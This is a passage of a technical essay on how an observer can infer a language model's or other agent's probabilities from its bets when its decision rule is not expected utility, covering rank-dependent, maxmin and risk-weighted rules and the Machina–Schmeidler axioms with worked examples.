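# Inferring an AI System's Credences from Its Choices When Its Decision Rule Is Non-Additive

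## What does it mean to read a belief off a choice?

A credence is a degree of belief in an event, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Nobody can observe a credence directly, so since the 1920s philosophers, statisticians and economists have looked for ways to infer it from other evidence, above all from what an agent chooses when the result depends on the event. A person who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. The standard method for inferring numerical credences from such choices assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it weights the value of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total. Many people don't choose this way, and AI systems may not either. Their choices may still carry information about their credences, but extracting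 it requires different assumptions.

Suppose a language model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and is offered a bet that gains two points if it rains and loses one point if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, and would break even if the chance of rain were only one in three, but the model declines it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a case with the same numbers, though not about the weather, to ask whether such a refusal is evidence that the model has no coherent belief.

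Suppose the model does have a credence about rain. Both the 60% it stated and its refusal are possible evidence of that credence. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that the stated number may be text with no connection to any decision the model would make, and that fine-tuning could teach a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. The refusal at least involves acting on the event, but it can have causes other than doubt about rain.

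Researchers can also bypass both and look at the model's internal activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), simple classifiers trained on those activations recovered a well-calibrated confidence signal that the model's stated probability distorted. This method needs access to the model's internals and often labelled examples, whereas an observer can collect choices from any system that acts. We also have no reason to expect the methods to agree exactly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats even the stated number and a calibrated confidence score as two lossy readouts of something richer inside the model.

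### States, events and acts

The usual vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) describes a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl makes a six-egg omelet if it is good but ruins the other five if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five but leaves a saucer to wash.

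The condition of the egg is the state of the world, which the cook is unsure about and cannot control. An event is a set of states. An outcome is what happens to the agent, and an act assigns an outcome to each state, so two options with the same outcome in every state are the same act, even if they are worded differently.

A bet on an event is an act that pays a better prize if the event happens and a worse one if it does not. With three states of tomorrow's weather and prizes in points, some acts look like this:

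| Act | Heavy rain | Light rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bet on heavy rain | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on dry weather | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Take 4 points for certain | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Rain here is the event made up of the first two states.

A choice can reveal a credence without looking like a bet. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) give models the record of a student who has failed every first-year course and ask whether to intervene. Unnecessary support costs 100, and missing a real dropout costs 1,000. If p is the credence that the student will drop out, intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100 and holding back has an expected cost of p × 1,000. These are equal when p = 100/1,100, or about 9%. A model that minimises expected cost and holds back must therefore have a credence below 9%. Even in this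 task, the small models often acted against probabilities they had just stated.

### From choices to probabilities

Subjective expected utility is the rule of choosing the act with the highest probability-weighted utility, using the agent's own probabilities. Write $f(s)$ for the outcome of act $f$ in state $s$, $u$ for the agent's utility and $P$ for its probabilities. The value of the act is

$$U(f)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

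Now let an agent choose between a bet on A and a bet on B. Both pay the good prize $x$ if they win and the bad prize $y$ if they lose. The bet on A has the value

$$P(A)\,u(x)+(1-P(A))\,u(y)=u(y)+P(A)\,[u(x)-u(y)],$$

and the bet on B has the same value with $P(B)$ in place of $P(A)$. Subtract one from the other and what remains is

$$[P(A)-P(B)]\,[u(x)-u(y)].$$

The second bracket is positive because $x$ is the better prize, so the agent weakly prefers the bet on A exactly when $P(A)\ge P(B)$. The observer only needs to know which prize the agent likes better, not how much it values either one.

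An agent's likelihood ordering is the ranking of events read off its choices between bets that share the same two prizes. Savage illustrates it with two eggs, one brown and one white. The experimenter offers a dollar if the person picks an egg that turns out to be good, and promises to swap both eggs for good ones whatever happens. If the person picks the brown egg, then for that person the brown egg is more likely to be good. Without the swap, the person's breakfast would depend on the same event as the dollar, and a dollar might be worth more to someone who has just lost an egg. Savage also assumes that the person would pick the same egg for a penny as for a dollar, an assumption he turns into a postulate.

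A single choice doesn't show whether an agent prefers the bet it picked or is indifferent, since an indifferent agent will still pick one. Savage suggests adding a bonus to the option the agent didn't pick. If any bonus, however small, flips the choice, the agent was indifferent.

To get a number from an ordering, the observer needs a scale, and a coin can provide one if the agent is convinced that it is fair. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences, all equally likely to the agent. Suppose it prefers a bet on rain to a bet on any 614 of those sequences, but prefers a bet on 615 of them to the bet on rain. Then its probability of rain lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, which is 60% to within a tenth of a percentage point. More tosses would narrow this range.

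There is a quicker route, through prices. Ask how much the agent would pay for a bet that returns one unit of money if A happens and nothing otherwise. At a price $q$ it gains $1-q$ if A happens and loses $q$ if not. If its utility is linear in money, so that each unit is worth as much to it as the last, the deal has an expected value of

$$P(A)(1-q)-(1-P(A))\,q=P(A)-q.$$

The agent should buy at any price below $P(A)$ and refuse at any price above it, so its highest buying price is its credence. The textbook chapter *Probabilism* calls this the betting interpretation and compares it to defining an object's mass by how many standard kilograms it balances.

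The price method depends heavily on linear utility, though. An agent whose utility is the square root of its money values each extra unit less. If it has one unit and a credence of 0.6 in rain, it is indifferent to buying a bet that pays one unit if it rains when the price is about 0.53. An observer who took that price for the agent's credence would be off by seven percentage points and could not detect the error from the price alone.

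### Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage

The philosopher Frank Ramsey started this line of work in a 1926 essay. He regarded a degree of belief as a cause of action and thought that "it has no precise meaning unless we specify how it is to be measured" (quoted in Bradley 2004, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*). He proposed to measure it, along with the agent's utilities, from preferences between options, but never fully proved that this would work.

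In 1931, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti approached this question through betting. In a passage that Maggis (2023) translates in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, de Finetti concedes that love or fear of risk may influence the terms of a single bet more than belief does. To avoid this problem, he imagined a bookmaker who must post a price for every event and then accept bets on either side at that price. He called the bookmaker coherent if no combination of bets could guarantee an opponent a profit, and he proved that a bookmaker is coherent exactly when the prices obey the laws of probability.

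In 1954, Savage listed conditions on an agent's preferences over acts and proved that any agent who meets them chooses as if it maximised expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem, the agent's probabilities are unique, and its utilities are fixed up to the choice of zero and unit. Zappia, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, credits Savage with making a compelling case that people *should* behave as though their beliefs were probabilities.

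Savage defined "more probable to this person" by the person's bets, which is a stronger claim than an observer needs and is open to objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two. Some people are bad at pursuing their own ends and therefore fail to bet on the event they think more likely. And someone who is indifferent between all outcomes has no reason to prefer any bet to another, yet could surely think rain more likely than snow. Both objections are much weaker if choices are only evidence about credence, because evidence can be misleading or missing.

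### Additivity

A probability is one member of a larger family. A weighting function $W$ gives each event a decision weight from 0 to 1 that never falls when the event is enlarged. It gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the event that covers every state. In the weather table $W(\text{rain})$ can't be smaller than $W(\text{heavy rain})$, because it rains whenever it rains heavily. That is nearly all the definition asks. A weighting function is additive if, in addition,

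$$W(A\cup B)=W(A)+W(B)$$

whenever A and B are disjoint, that is, cannot both happen. An additive weighting function is a probability measure. A decision rule is non-additive when its weights need not add up this way. It might, for example, give heavy rain 0.2, light rain 0.2 and rain as a whole 0.6.

If de Finetti's bookmaker used those weights as prices, an opponent could guarantee a profit. The opponent would buy the bets on heavy rain and light rain for a total of 0.4 and sell the bookmaker a bet on rain for 0.6. If it rains, the opponent collects one unit and pays one out. If it stays dry, none of the bets pays. Either way, the opponent keeps 0.2. Nobody can do this when the prices are additive, because every combination of bets then has an expected value of zero at the bookmaker's own probabilities, and a combination worth zero on average can't make a profit in every state.

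This is a good argument about bookmakers, but an observer can learn much less from it about agents that are free to decline bets, as most are. The model in the rain example could decline the bet, and did. Nobody could have made a sure profit from that refusal, so the threat of a sure loss is no reason to think that the weights behind it were additive.

### What a choice mixes together

That refusal has at least three possible explanations. The model's credence in rain may be below one third, in which case the stated 60% was wrong. Or its credence may be 0.6, and it may have declined because of an aversion to losing points. If the utility of no change is zero, declining is correct when losing one point is more than one and a half times as bad as gaining two points is good. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that risk aversion could explain why models behave differently when a decision is framed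 as a bet.

The remaining possibility is that the model has a credence of 0.6 and values points linearly but is wary of acting on a probability it hasn't been told, so when it chooses, it gives rain a weight $W(\text{rain})$ smaller than its credence. If the bet is worth $-1+3W(\text{rain})$ to the model, it declines whenever that weight is below one third.

A yes-or-no choice reflects an agent's beliefs, how it values the outcomes, and its attitude to uncertainty. With people, experimenters usually deal with the value of outcomes by paying in money and assuming that more is better. Yamin, Tang and colleagues consider it hard to justify assuming any particular utility for a language model, and doubt that anyone can credibly pay one in a simulated task. Offering two bets with the same two prizes helps a good deal, because the value of the prizes drops out of the comparison. The attitude to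 uncertainty still affects the choice, so an agent that dislikes unknown chances may prefer a bet on a fair coin to a bet on rain even if it thinks rain is more likely to win.

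## What does a non-additive decision rule do to an agent's bets?

Take an agent that dislikes unknown chances in this way. It faces three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which will happen, and its credences in them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its utility is linear in money. It takes known chances at face value, so it will pay up to 0.50 for a bet that returns one unit if a fair coin lands heads. But nobody has told it the chances of A, B and C, and when it has only its own credence $p$ to go on, it gives an event the decision weight

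$$W=0.1+0.6p$$

whenever $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The impossible event still gets 0 and the certain event 1.

This example agent has linear utility, so the most it will pay for a bet that returns one unit if an event occurs is the event's decision weight. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utility would pay up to its credence in the event.

| Event | Credence | Price of a bet on it | Price of a bet against it |
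|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The agent is as confident of A as it is of heads, but it will pay only 0.40 for the bet on A. Its prices for the bets on A, B and C add up to 0.90, although the three bets together are certain to return one unit.

Several decision rules lead to prices like these. They are based on quite different assumptions about what happens inside the agent, and some don't require it to have a single probability for each event.

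### Ranking the outcomes

If we extend $W$ to acts with more than two outcomes by multiplying each outcome's utility by the weight of its event and adding up, an act can be valued below its worst outcome. The example agent would value an act that pays 10 if A happens, 10.01 if B does and 10.02 if C does at about 9.01, less than a sure 10. Gilboa (1987), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, warns that straightforward definitions of an expectation cause this kind of problem when the weights are non-additive. He instead uses an integral that the mathematician Gustave Choquet defined in the 1950s.

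Rank the act's outcomes from best to worst, $x_1\ge x_2\ge\dots\ge x_n$, and let $E_j$ be the event on which the act pays $x_j$. The rank-dependent, or Choquet, value of the act is

$$V=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\pi_j\,u(x_j),\qquad \pi_j=W(E_1\cup\dots\cup E_j)-W(E_1\cup\dots\cup E_{j-1}).$$

The best outcome gets the weight of its own event. Each worse outcome gets the weight of the event that the agent receives that outcome or a better one, minus the weight of the event that it receives a better one.

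Let the example agent consider an act that pays 10 if A, 5 if B and 0 if C. A has the best outcome, so its weight is $W(A)=0.40$. The agent's credence in "A or B" is 0.8, which gives that event a weight of 0.58, so B adds 0.18. C gets the remaining 0.42. The act is worth

$$0.40\times10+0.18\times5+0.42\times0=4.9,$$

whereas its expected value at the agent's own credences is 6.5.

Now reverse the payoffs, so that the act pays 0 if A, 5 if B and 10 if C. The weight of A rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and the weight of C falls from 0.42 to 0.22, although the agent hasn't changed its mind about either event. Its weights for every rank are:

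| Event | Best outcome | Middle outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

For an agent that maximises expected utility, all three numbers in each row would equal the agent's credence. *Source Theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2023) describes departures from expected utility as changes in an event's weight from act to act.

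John Quiggin published a rank-dependent rule for known probabilities in 1982. Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) derived one for unknown probabilities in a framework that also includes lotteries with known chances. Gilboa dropped the lotteries and worked in Savage's setting of states and acts. He counts Quiggin's results as a special case of the non-additive theory.

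### The worst case over a set of priors

An agent may have no single probability for A. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms in 1989 for an agent that uses a set of priors $\mathcal P$, computes the expected utility of an act under every measure in the set, and judges the act by the lowest result:

$$V(f)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

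Suppose the set contains every mixture of 80% of the measure (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 20% of any other measure on the three events. The probability of A ranges from 0.40 to 0.60. An agent with linear utility prices a bet on A at 0.40, because that is the worst case for the bet. The worst case for a bet against A is that A has probability 0.60, so the agent prices this bet at 0.40 too. The agent's beliefs don't change between the two bets, because the set stays the same and only the worst measure in it changes.

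Maxmin and rank-dependent utility overlap when $W$ is convex, meaning that $W(A\cup B)+W(A\cap B)\ge W(A)+W(B)$ for all events. The Choquet value of an act then equals its lowest expected utility over all the probability measures that give every event at least its weight. The example agent is outside this overlap. It prices the bets on B and C at 0.28 and 0.22, or 0.50 in total, but pays only 0.40 for a bet on "B or C". No maxmin agent with linear utility could do this, because the lowest probability of "B or C" can't be smaller than the lowest probability of B plus the lowest probability of C.

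Alpha-maxmin is less gloomy. It gives a weight $\alpha$ to the worst case and $1-\alpha$ to the best:

$$V(f)=\alpha\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_s P(s)u(f(s))+(1-\alpha)\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_s P(s)u(f(s)).$$

The example agent does fit this rule. Let the set contain every mixture of 60% of its credences and 40% of any probability distribution, and let $\alpha$ be 0.75. The act that pays 10, 5 and 0 has a lowest expected value of 3.9 and a highest of 7.9, so its value is again $0.75\times3.9+0.25\times7.9=4.9$. The two rules agree on every other act too, so the agent's choices cannot show which one it follows.

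Even within alpha-maxmin, more than one combination of caution ($\alpha$) and uncertainty (the set of probability measures) may fit an agent's choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states, where the middle one has a known probability of one third. An agent with $\alpha=0.75$ and the set of all measures consistent with that probability makes the same choices as a more cautious agent with $\alpha=1$ and a narrower set, in which each of the other states has a probability between one sixth and one half.

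### The chance of doing better

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, keeps a single probability for each event and adds an attitude to risk. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds up the possible improvements on it. With the outcomes now ranked from worst to best, $x_1\le\dots\le x_n$, the value of an act is

$$u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least }x_i)\big)\,[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})].$$

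The risk function $r$ rises from 0 to 1 and fixes how much a possible improvement counts. If $r(p)=p$, the formula is expected utility.

Buchak's example is a choice between a dull job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser narrowly prefers it. Someone who weights probabilities by $r(p)=p^2$ gives the 80% chance of gaining three units above the guaranteed 1 a weight of 0.64, the 30% chance of a further two a weight of 0.09, and the 1% chance of the last unit a weight of 0.0001. The start-up is then worth only 3.10. With $r(p)=\sqrt p$ it is worth 4.88.

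Algebraically, this is the rank-dependent rule with $W(E)=r(P(E))$. But Buchak's agent also applies $r$ to known chances, so with $r(p)=p^2$ and linear utility it would pay only 0.25 for the bet on heads. The example agent pays 0.50 because it discounts only the chances it has to estimate itself.

### Two outcomes

For a bet on $E$ that pays $x$ if it wins and a worse prize $y$ if it loses, all these rules reduce to

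$$V=W(E)\,u(x)+(1-W(E))\,u(y).$$

Baillon and colleagues call this form biseparable utility. What $W(E)$ stands for depends on the rule:

| Rule | $W(E)$ |
|---|---|
| Rank-dependent utility | The weight of $E$ |
| Maxmin | The lowest $P(E)$ in the set |
| Alpha-maxmin | $\alpha$ times the lowest $P(E)$ plus $1-\alpha$ times the highest |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | $r(P(E))$ |

For maxmin, the expected utility of the bet is $u(y)+P(E)[u(x)-u(y)]$, which is smallest where $P(E)$ is smallest. The other rows follow in the same way. An observer who sees only two-outcome bets therefore learns about $W$, whichever of these rules the agent follows.

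The smooth ambiguity model doesn't fit this form. In Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, the agent has probabilities $\mu$ over the measures it thinks relevant. It computes the expected utility of an act under each measure, passes the results through an increasing function $\varphi$, and averages them:

$$V(f)=\sum_{P}\mu(P)\;\varphi\Big(\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))\Big).$$

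Suppose an agent with linear utility thinks it equally likely that the chance of $E$ is 0.2 or 0.8, and let $\varphi$ be the square root. A bet that pays 1 if $E$ happens and 0 otherwise is worth a sure 0.45 to the agent, which suggests a weight of 0.45. If the bet pays 2 or 1 instead, it is worth about 1.485, which suggests a weight of 0.485. If it pays 101 or 100, the suggested weight is almost exactly 0.50. Since the weight depends on the prizes, no single $W(E)$ fits all three bets. Klibanoff and colleagues show that maxmin is a limiting case of this rule, reached when aversion to ambiguity is infinite.

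### What goes wrong if the observer assumes expected utility

Suppose an observer sees the prices 0.40, 0.28 and 0.22 and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. The prices sum to 0.90 instead of 1, but the observer may attribute this to a margin the agent keeps for itself and divide each price by 0.90. This gives estimated credences of 0.444, 0.311 and 0.244, but the agent's actual credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

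The ranking is right, but the numbers are wrong and lead to a wrong prediction. If "B or C" were more likely than A, as the numbers imply, the agent would pay more to bet on it. But the agent will pay 0.40 for either bet.

Rescaling fails because each price includes the same 0.1, however likely the event is. These constants add up to 0.3 of the 0.90 total, so the observer's estimate gives two thirds of its weight to the agent's credences and one third to an even split among the three events. With ten events, the even split would get more than 60% of the weight.

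Prices that add up to one can also differ from the agent's credences. If A is split into two halves that the agent finds equally likely, each half has a credence of 0.25 and a price of 0.25. The four prices are then 0.25, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.22, which add up to one. The observer would see no need to rescale them but would still be wrong about B and C. Only a further bet, such as the one on A as a whole at 0.40, would reveal the error. The observer can recover the credences from the agent's choices, but not by rescaling the prices.

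### Pessimism and insensitivity

Plot decision weight against probability and an expected-utility maximiser's curve is the diagonal. Baillon and colleagues distinguish two ways of leaving it.

Pessimism means that bad outcomes get more than their share of the weight. On a weighting curve $w$ it amounts to

$$w(p)+w(1-p)\le 1,$$

so a bet on an event and a bet against it are together worth no more than the unit they are certain to return. For the example agent the two prices always add up to 0.80.

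Insensitivity means that the weights respond too little to differences in probability in the middle of the range and too much near 0 and 1. The example agent's curve has a slope of 0.6 instead of 1 and jumps at both ends. It crosses the diagonal at 0.25, which is why the agent overprices the bet on C even though it is a pessimist. An event also counts for less when its outcome is in the middle than when it is best or worst. B's weight is 0.18 when its outcome is in the middle, 0.28 when it is best and 0.48 when it is worst. Baillon and colleagues regard pessimism as motivational and insensitivity as cognitive, a tendency to treat all uncertain events alike.

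An agent can be insensitive or pessimistic without being both. With the curve $w(p)=0.2+0.6p$, it is insensitive but not pessimistic, because its prices for bets on and against an event always add up to one. Its prices for A, B and C are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.32, which rescale to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27, too close to an even split. With the curve $w(p)=p^2$, the agent is pessimistic but not insensitive. Its prices are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, too far from an even split. So an observer who knows only that the weights are non-additive can't tell whether the rescaled numbers are too even or too uneven.

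### Is it rational to choose this way?

An observer can study non-additive decision rules without approving of them, but whether they are rational affects what the observer should expect of a careful agent. If non-additive weights were simply mistakes, such an agent should abandon them on reflection.

Schmeidler's version weakens the independence axiom of expected utility in a way that is easy to defend. The full axiom says that an agent who prefers $f$ to $g$ must still prefer $f$ after both are mixed with the same third act $h$. But $h$ might cancel the uncertainty in one of them and not in the other. The example agent pays 0.40 for a bet on A and 0.40 for a bet against it, yet half of each bet together return a sure 0.50. Schmeidler requires independence only among comonotonic acts, whose payoffs never put two states in opposite orders, so they can't hedge each other in this way. This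 allows an agent to value a hedge, which the full axiom would forbid.

Buchak argues from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences maximise expected utility. But both preferences fit her rule if $r(p)=p^2$ and the utilities of nothing, \$1 million and \$5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The sure million is then worth 1 and the gamble 0.9901, while the 10% chance of \$5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11% chance of \$1 million is worth 0.0121. Buchak thinks these people care more about how things go in the worse states, and that they aren't confused. In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), she adds that people tend to keep these preferences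 after hearing the argument against them, but not when they learn that their preferences are circular.

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that a million dollars is itself a gamble over the lives one might lead with it. Treating prizes as gambles makes no difference to expected utility, but it does to Buchak's rule. Once each prize has a wide enough spread of outcomes, risk functions of the form $p^x$ no longer yield the Allais preferences. Buchak answers that the spreads may be skewed and that people take the prizes in the puzzle at face value. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, find technical and philosophical faults in both answers.

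De Finetti's older objection is that such an agent can be led into a sure loss. This can happen to the example agent if it evaluates bets one at a time. If the possibilities are divided into ten events, each with a credence of 0.1, the agent will pay 0.16 for a bet on each, or 1.60 in total for bets that together are certain to return one unit. It can also miss a sure gain. If it is offered the bets on A, B and C at 0.41, 0.29 and 0.23, it refuses each one and forgoes a certain profit of 0.07.

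The philosopher James Joyce objected to Buchak that an agent with a non-additive rule can miss a sure gain by judging bets one at a time. In his example, Jacob has linear utility and $r(p)=p^2$. One bookmaker offers Jacob a \$1 bet on an event of probability 0.3 for 10 cents, and a second will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Taken alone, the bet is worth 9 cents to Jacob as a buyer, and he would want at least 51 cents to sell it. If he judges each offer alone, he refuses both and forgoes a sure 40 cents. Buchak replies that a sensible agent considers both offers together. If Jacob knows both are coming, he will see that accepting both is best and buy the first bet as part of that plan. If he doesn't know, then on her view he misses the money through ignorance rather than irrationality.

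The same reply works for the example agent and the ten bets. If the agent keeps track of what it holds, it will pay 0.16 for the first bet, 0.06 for each of the next eight and 0.36 for the last, for a total of exactly one unit. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly points out that sure-loss arguments for additivity need at least three bets, and that it isn't clear why an agent that cares about its overall result should accept all of them. In *Dutch Books*, Diecidue and Wakker (2002) showed that applying de Finetti's principle only to comonotonic bets leads to rank-dependent utility instead of additive probabilities.

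This seems a good answer to the sure-loss objection, but it requires a lot of foresight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) cites a 1988 proof by the economist Peter Hammond that agents who depart from expected utility either choose inconsistently over time or care about more than consequences. Defenders of the rival rules either deny that the argument applies to their rules or accept the result as harmless. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2020), Buchak maintains that her agents are rational but grants that the theory has drawbacks.

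If the defence works, a non-additive agent's bets are harder for an observer to interpret, because its price for each bet depends on the other bets it holds and expects. The 0.06 that the example agent pays for its second bet in the series of ten depends as much on the first bet as on the event, so an observer who doesn't know about the first bet will misread it.

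## Which axioms let a probability be recovered without expected utility?

The example agent's prices are a poor guide to its credences, but its choices between bets with the same two prizes still rank A above B and B above C, as its credences do. Any rule that gives a larger credence a larger weight produces the same order.

An observer can't assume that an agent's weights come from credences, because the agent may have weights without any underlying probability. Savage's axioms guarantee a probability, but they also imply expected utility. Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, looked for axioms that guarantee a probability without implying expected utility.

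### Changing the prizes

Savage's axiom of weak comparative probability, P4, is about bets on two events $E$ and $F$. Let $x$ be a better prize than $y$, and $x'$ a better prize than $y'$.

| Act | E but not F | F but not E | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on E, first prizes | $x$ | $y$ | $x$ | $y$ |
| Bet on F, first prizes | $y$ | $x$ | $x$ | $y$ |
| Bet on E, second prizes | $x'$ | $y'$ | $x'$ | $y'$ |
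| Bet on F, second prizes | $y'$ | $x'$ | $x'$ | $y'$ |

P4 requires that, for all events E and F, an agent who weakly prefers betting on E to betting on F with one pair of prizes, a better one for winning and a worse one for losing, has the same preference with every other such pair. Someone who would rather win one dollar on rain than on snow, but two dollars on snow than on rain, violates it. An observer cannot tell from these choices which of the two the person thinks more likely.

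An agent with smooth ambiguity preferences can also violate P4. The agent in the earlier example valued a bet on E at 0.45 when the prizes were 1 and 0, and at about 1.485 when they were 2 and 1. If it knows that another event F has probability 0.47, it values the same bets on F at 0.47 and 1.47. It therefore prefers to bet on F when the prizes are 1 and 0, but on E when they are 2 and 1.

But every rule that values bets through a weighting function satisfies P4, whatever $W$ looks like. The bets on E and F then differ in value by $[W(E)-W(F)]\,[u(x)-u(y)]$, and changing the prizes can't change the sign. This makes P4 far too weak to establish that an agent has a probability. Compare the example agent with a second agent that differs from it in only two weights:

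| Event | Example agent's weight | Second agent's weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A or B | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| A or C | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| B or C | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The second agent prefers the bet on A to the bet on B, so a probability that fits its choices must have $P(A)>P(B)$. It also prefers the bet on "B or C" to the bet on "A or C", which requires $P(B)+P(C)>P(A)+P(C)$. No probability satisfies both inequalities, yet the agent passes every possible test of P4 because it ranks events the same way for every pair of prizes.

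### Changing the payoffs elsewhere

Machina and Schmeidler's axiom of strong comparative probability, P4\*, also varies the acts' payoffs when neither event happens. E and F must now be disjoint. As before, $x$ is better than $y$ and $x'$ is better than $y'$, while $h$ and $h'$ can be any payoffs, including ones that differ from state to state.

| Act | E | F | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $x$ | $y$ | $h$ |
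| Second | $y$ | $x$ | $h$ |
| Third | $x'$ | $y'$ | $h'$ |
| Fourth | $y'$ | $x'$ | $h'$ |

P4\* requires that an agent who weakly prefers the first act to the second also weakly prefers the third to the fourth.

This does separate our two agents. Let each choose between 10 on A with 0 on B and 10 on B with 0 on A, and vary what both acts pay on C:

| Payoff on C | Example agent: 10 on A | Example agent: 10 on B | Second agent: 10 on A | Second agent: 10 on B |
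|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.2 |

The example agent always prefers the 10 to be paid on A. The second agent changes its preference when both acts also pay the same amount on C. The best-known examples of people violating P4\* in this way come from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn problems.

P4\* implies P4. If two bets are on overlapping events, both pay the good prize on the overlap, so the overlap can count as part of "elsewhere". The remaining parts of the two events are disjoint, as P4\* requires.

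### The Machina–Schmeidler theorem

Savage's theorem, for acts with finitely many outcomes, uses six axioms. Machina and Schmeidler keep four of them, drop one and strengthen one.

| Axiom | Requirement | Machina and Schmeidler |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive. | Keep |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | If two acts pay the same outside some event, changing that common payoff doesn't change the preference between them. | Drop |
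| P3 | Replacing an outcome by a better one on an event the agent treats as possible makes the act better. | Keep |
| P4 | The ranking of two events by bets doesn't depend on the prizes. | Replace with P4\* |
| P5 | The agent prefers some outcome to some other. | Keep |
| P6 | If the agent prefers $f$ to $g$, then for any outcome there is a finite division of the states so fine that putting this outcome on one cell of either act doesn't reverse the preference. | Keep |

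P4\* is weaker than P2 and P4 together. In *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*, Kopylov derives P4\* from P2 and P4 in three steps. P2 lets us replace $h$ with the losing prize everywhere, which turns the two acts into ordinary bets. P4 then lets us change the prizes, and P2 lets us put $h'$ in the remaining states. The converse fails because an agent can satisfy P4\* and violate P2.

The Allais preferences are an example. Let one of a hundred tickets decide the prize, in millions of dollars:

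| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The gamble | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| An 11% chance of a million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A 10% chance of five million | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The first two acts agree on tickets 12 to 100, and so do the last two. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers the first act to the second to prefer the third to the fourth, but many people don't. P4\* doesn't constrain these choices, because the acts in each pair do more than swap two prizes between two events. Buchak's chooser with $r(p)=p^2$ has the Allais preferences and always satisfies P4\*.

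The theorem holds in both directions. An agent satisfies P1, P3, P4\*, P5 and P6 exactly when there is a probability measure $P$ and a function $V$ such that the agent ranks acts by

$$U(f)=V\big(x_1,P(E_1);\;\dots\;;x_n,P(E_n)\big),$$

where $E_j$ is the event on which $f$ pays $x_j$. The measure is additive and unique. An agent of this kind is probabilistically sophisticated: once we know how likely each outcome of an act is, nothing else about the act matters to it. $V$ has to rise when probability moves from a worse outcome to a better one, and it has to change continuously as one distribution blends into another. Apart from that, it can be expected utility, rank-dependent utility with a continuous curve, or something nobody has named. The observer doesn't have to work out what $V$ is to find $P$.

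### How bets turn into numbers

The proof starts from the agent's likelihood ordering. P1 makes this ordering complete and transitive, and P4, which is part of P4\*, makes it independent of the prizes.

Additivity comes from changing the payoff outside E and F. Let G be an event disjoint from E and F. The bets on E and F both pay the bad prize on G. If both pay the good prize on G instead, they become bets on "E or G" and "F or G", and under P4\* the agent's preference between them can't change. So E is at least as likely as F exactly when "E or G" is at least as likely as "F or G". The second agent fails at this step.

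P6 then provides a ruler. Together with the ordering, it guarantees that for every number $n$ there is a way to divide the states into $n$ events that the agent finds equally likely. Let $k(E,n)$ be the largest number of these events that are together no more likely than E. The probability of E is at least $k(E,n)/n$ and less than one step above it, unless E is certain, and

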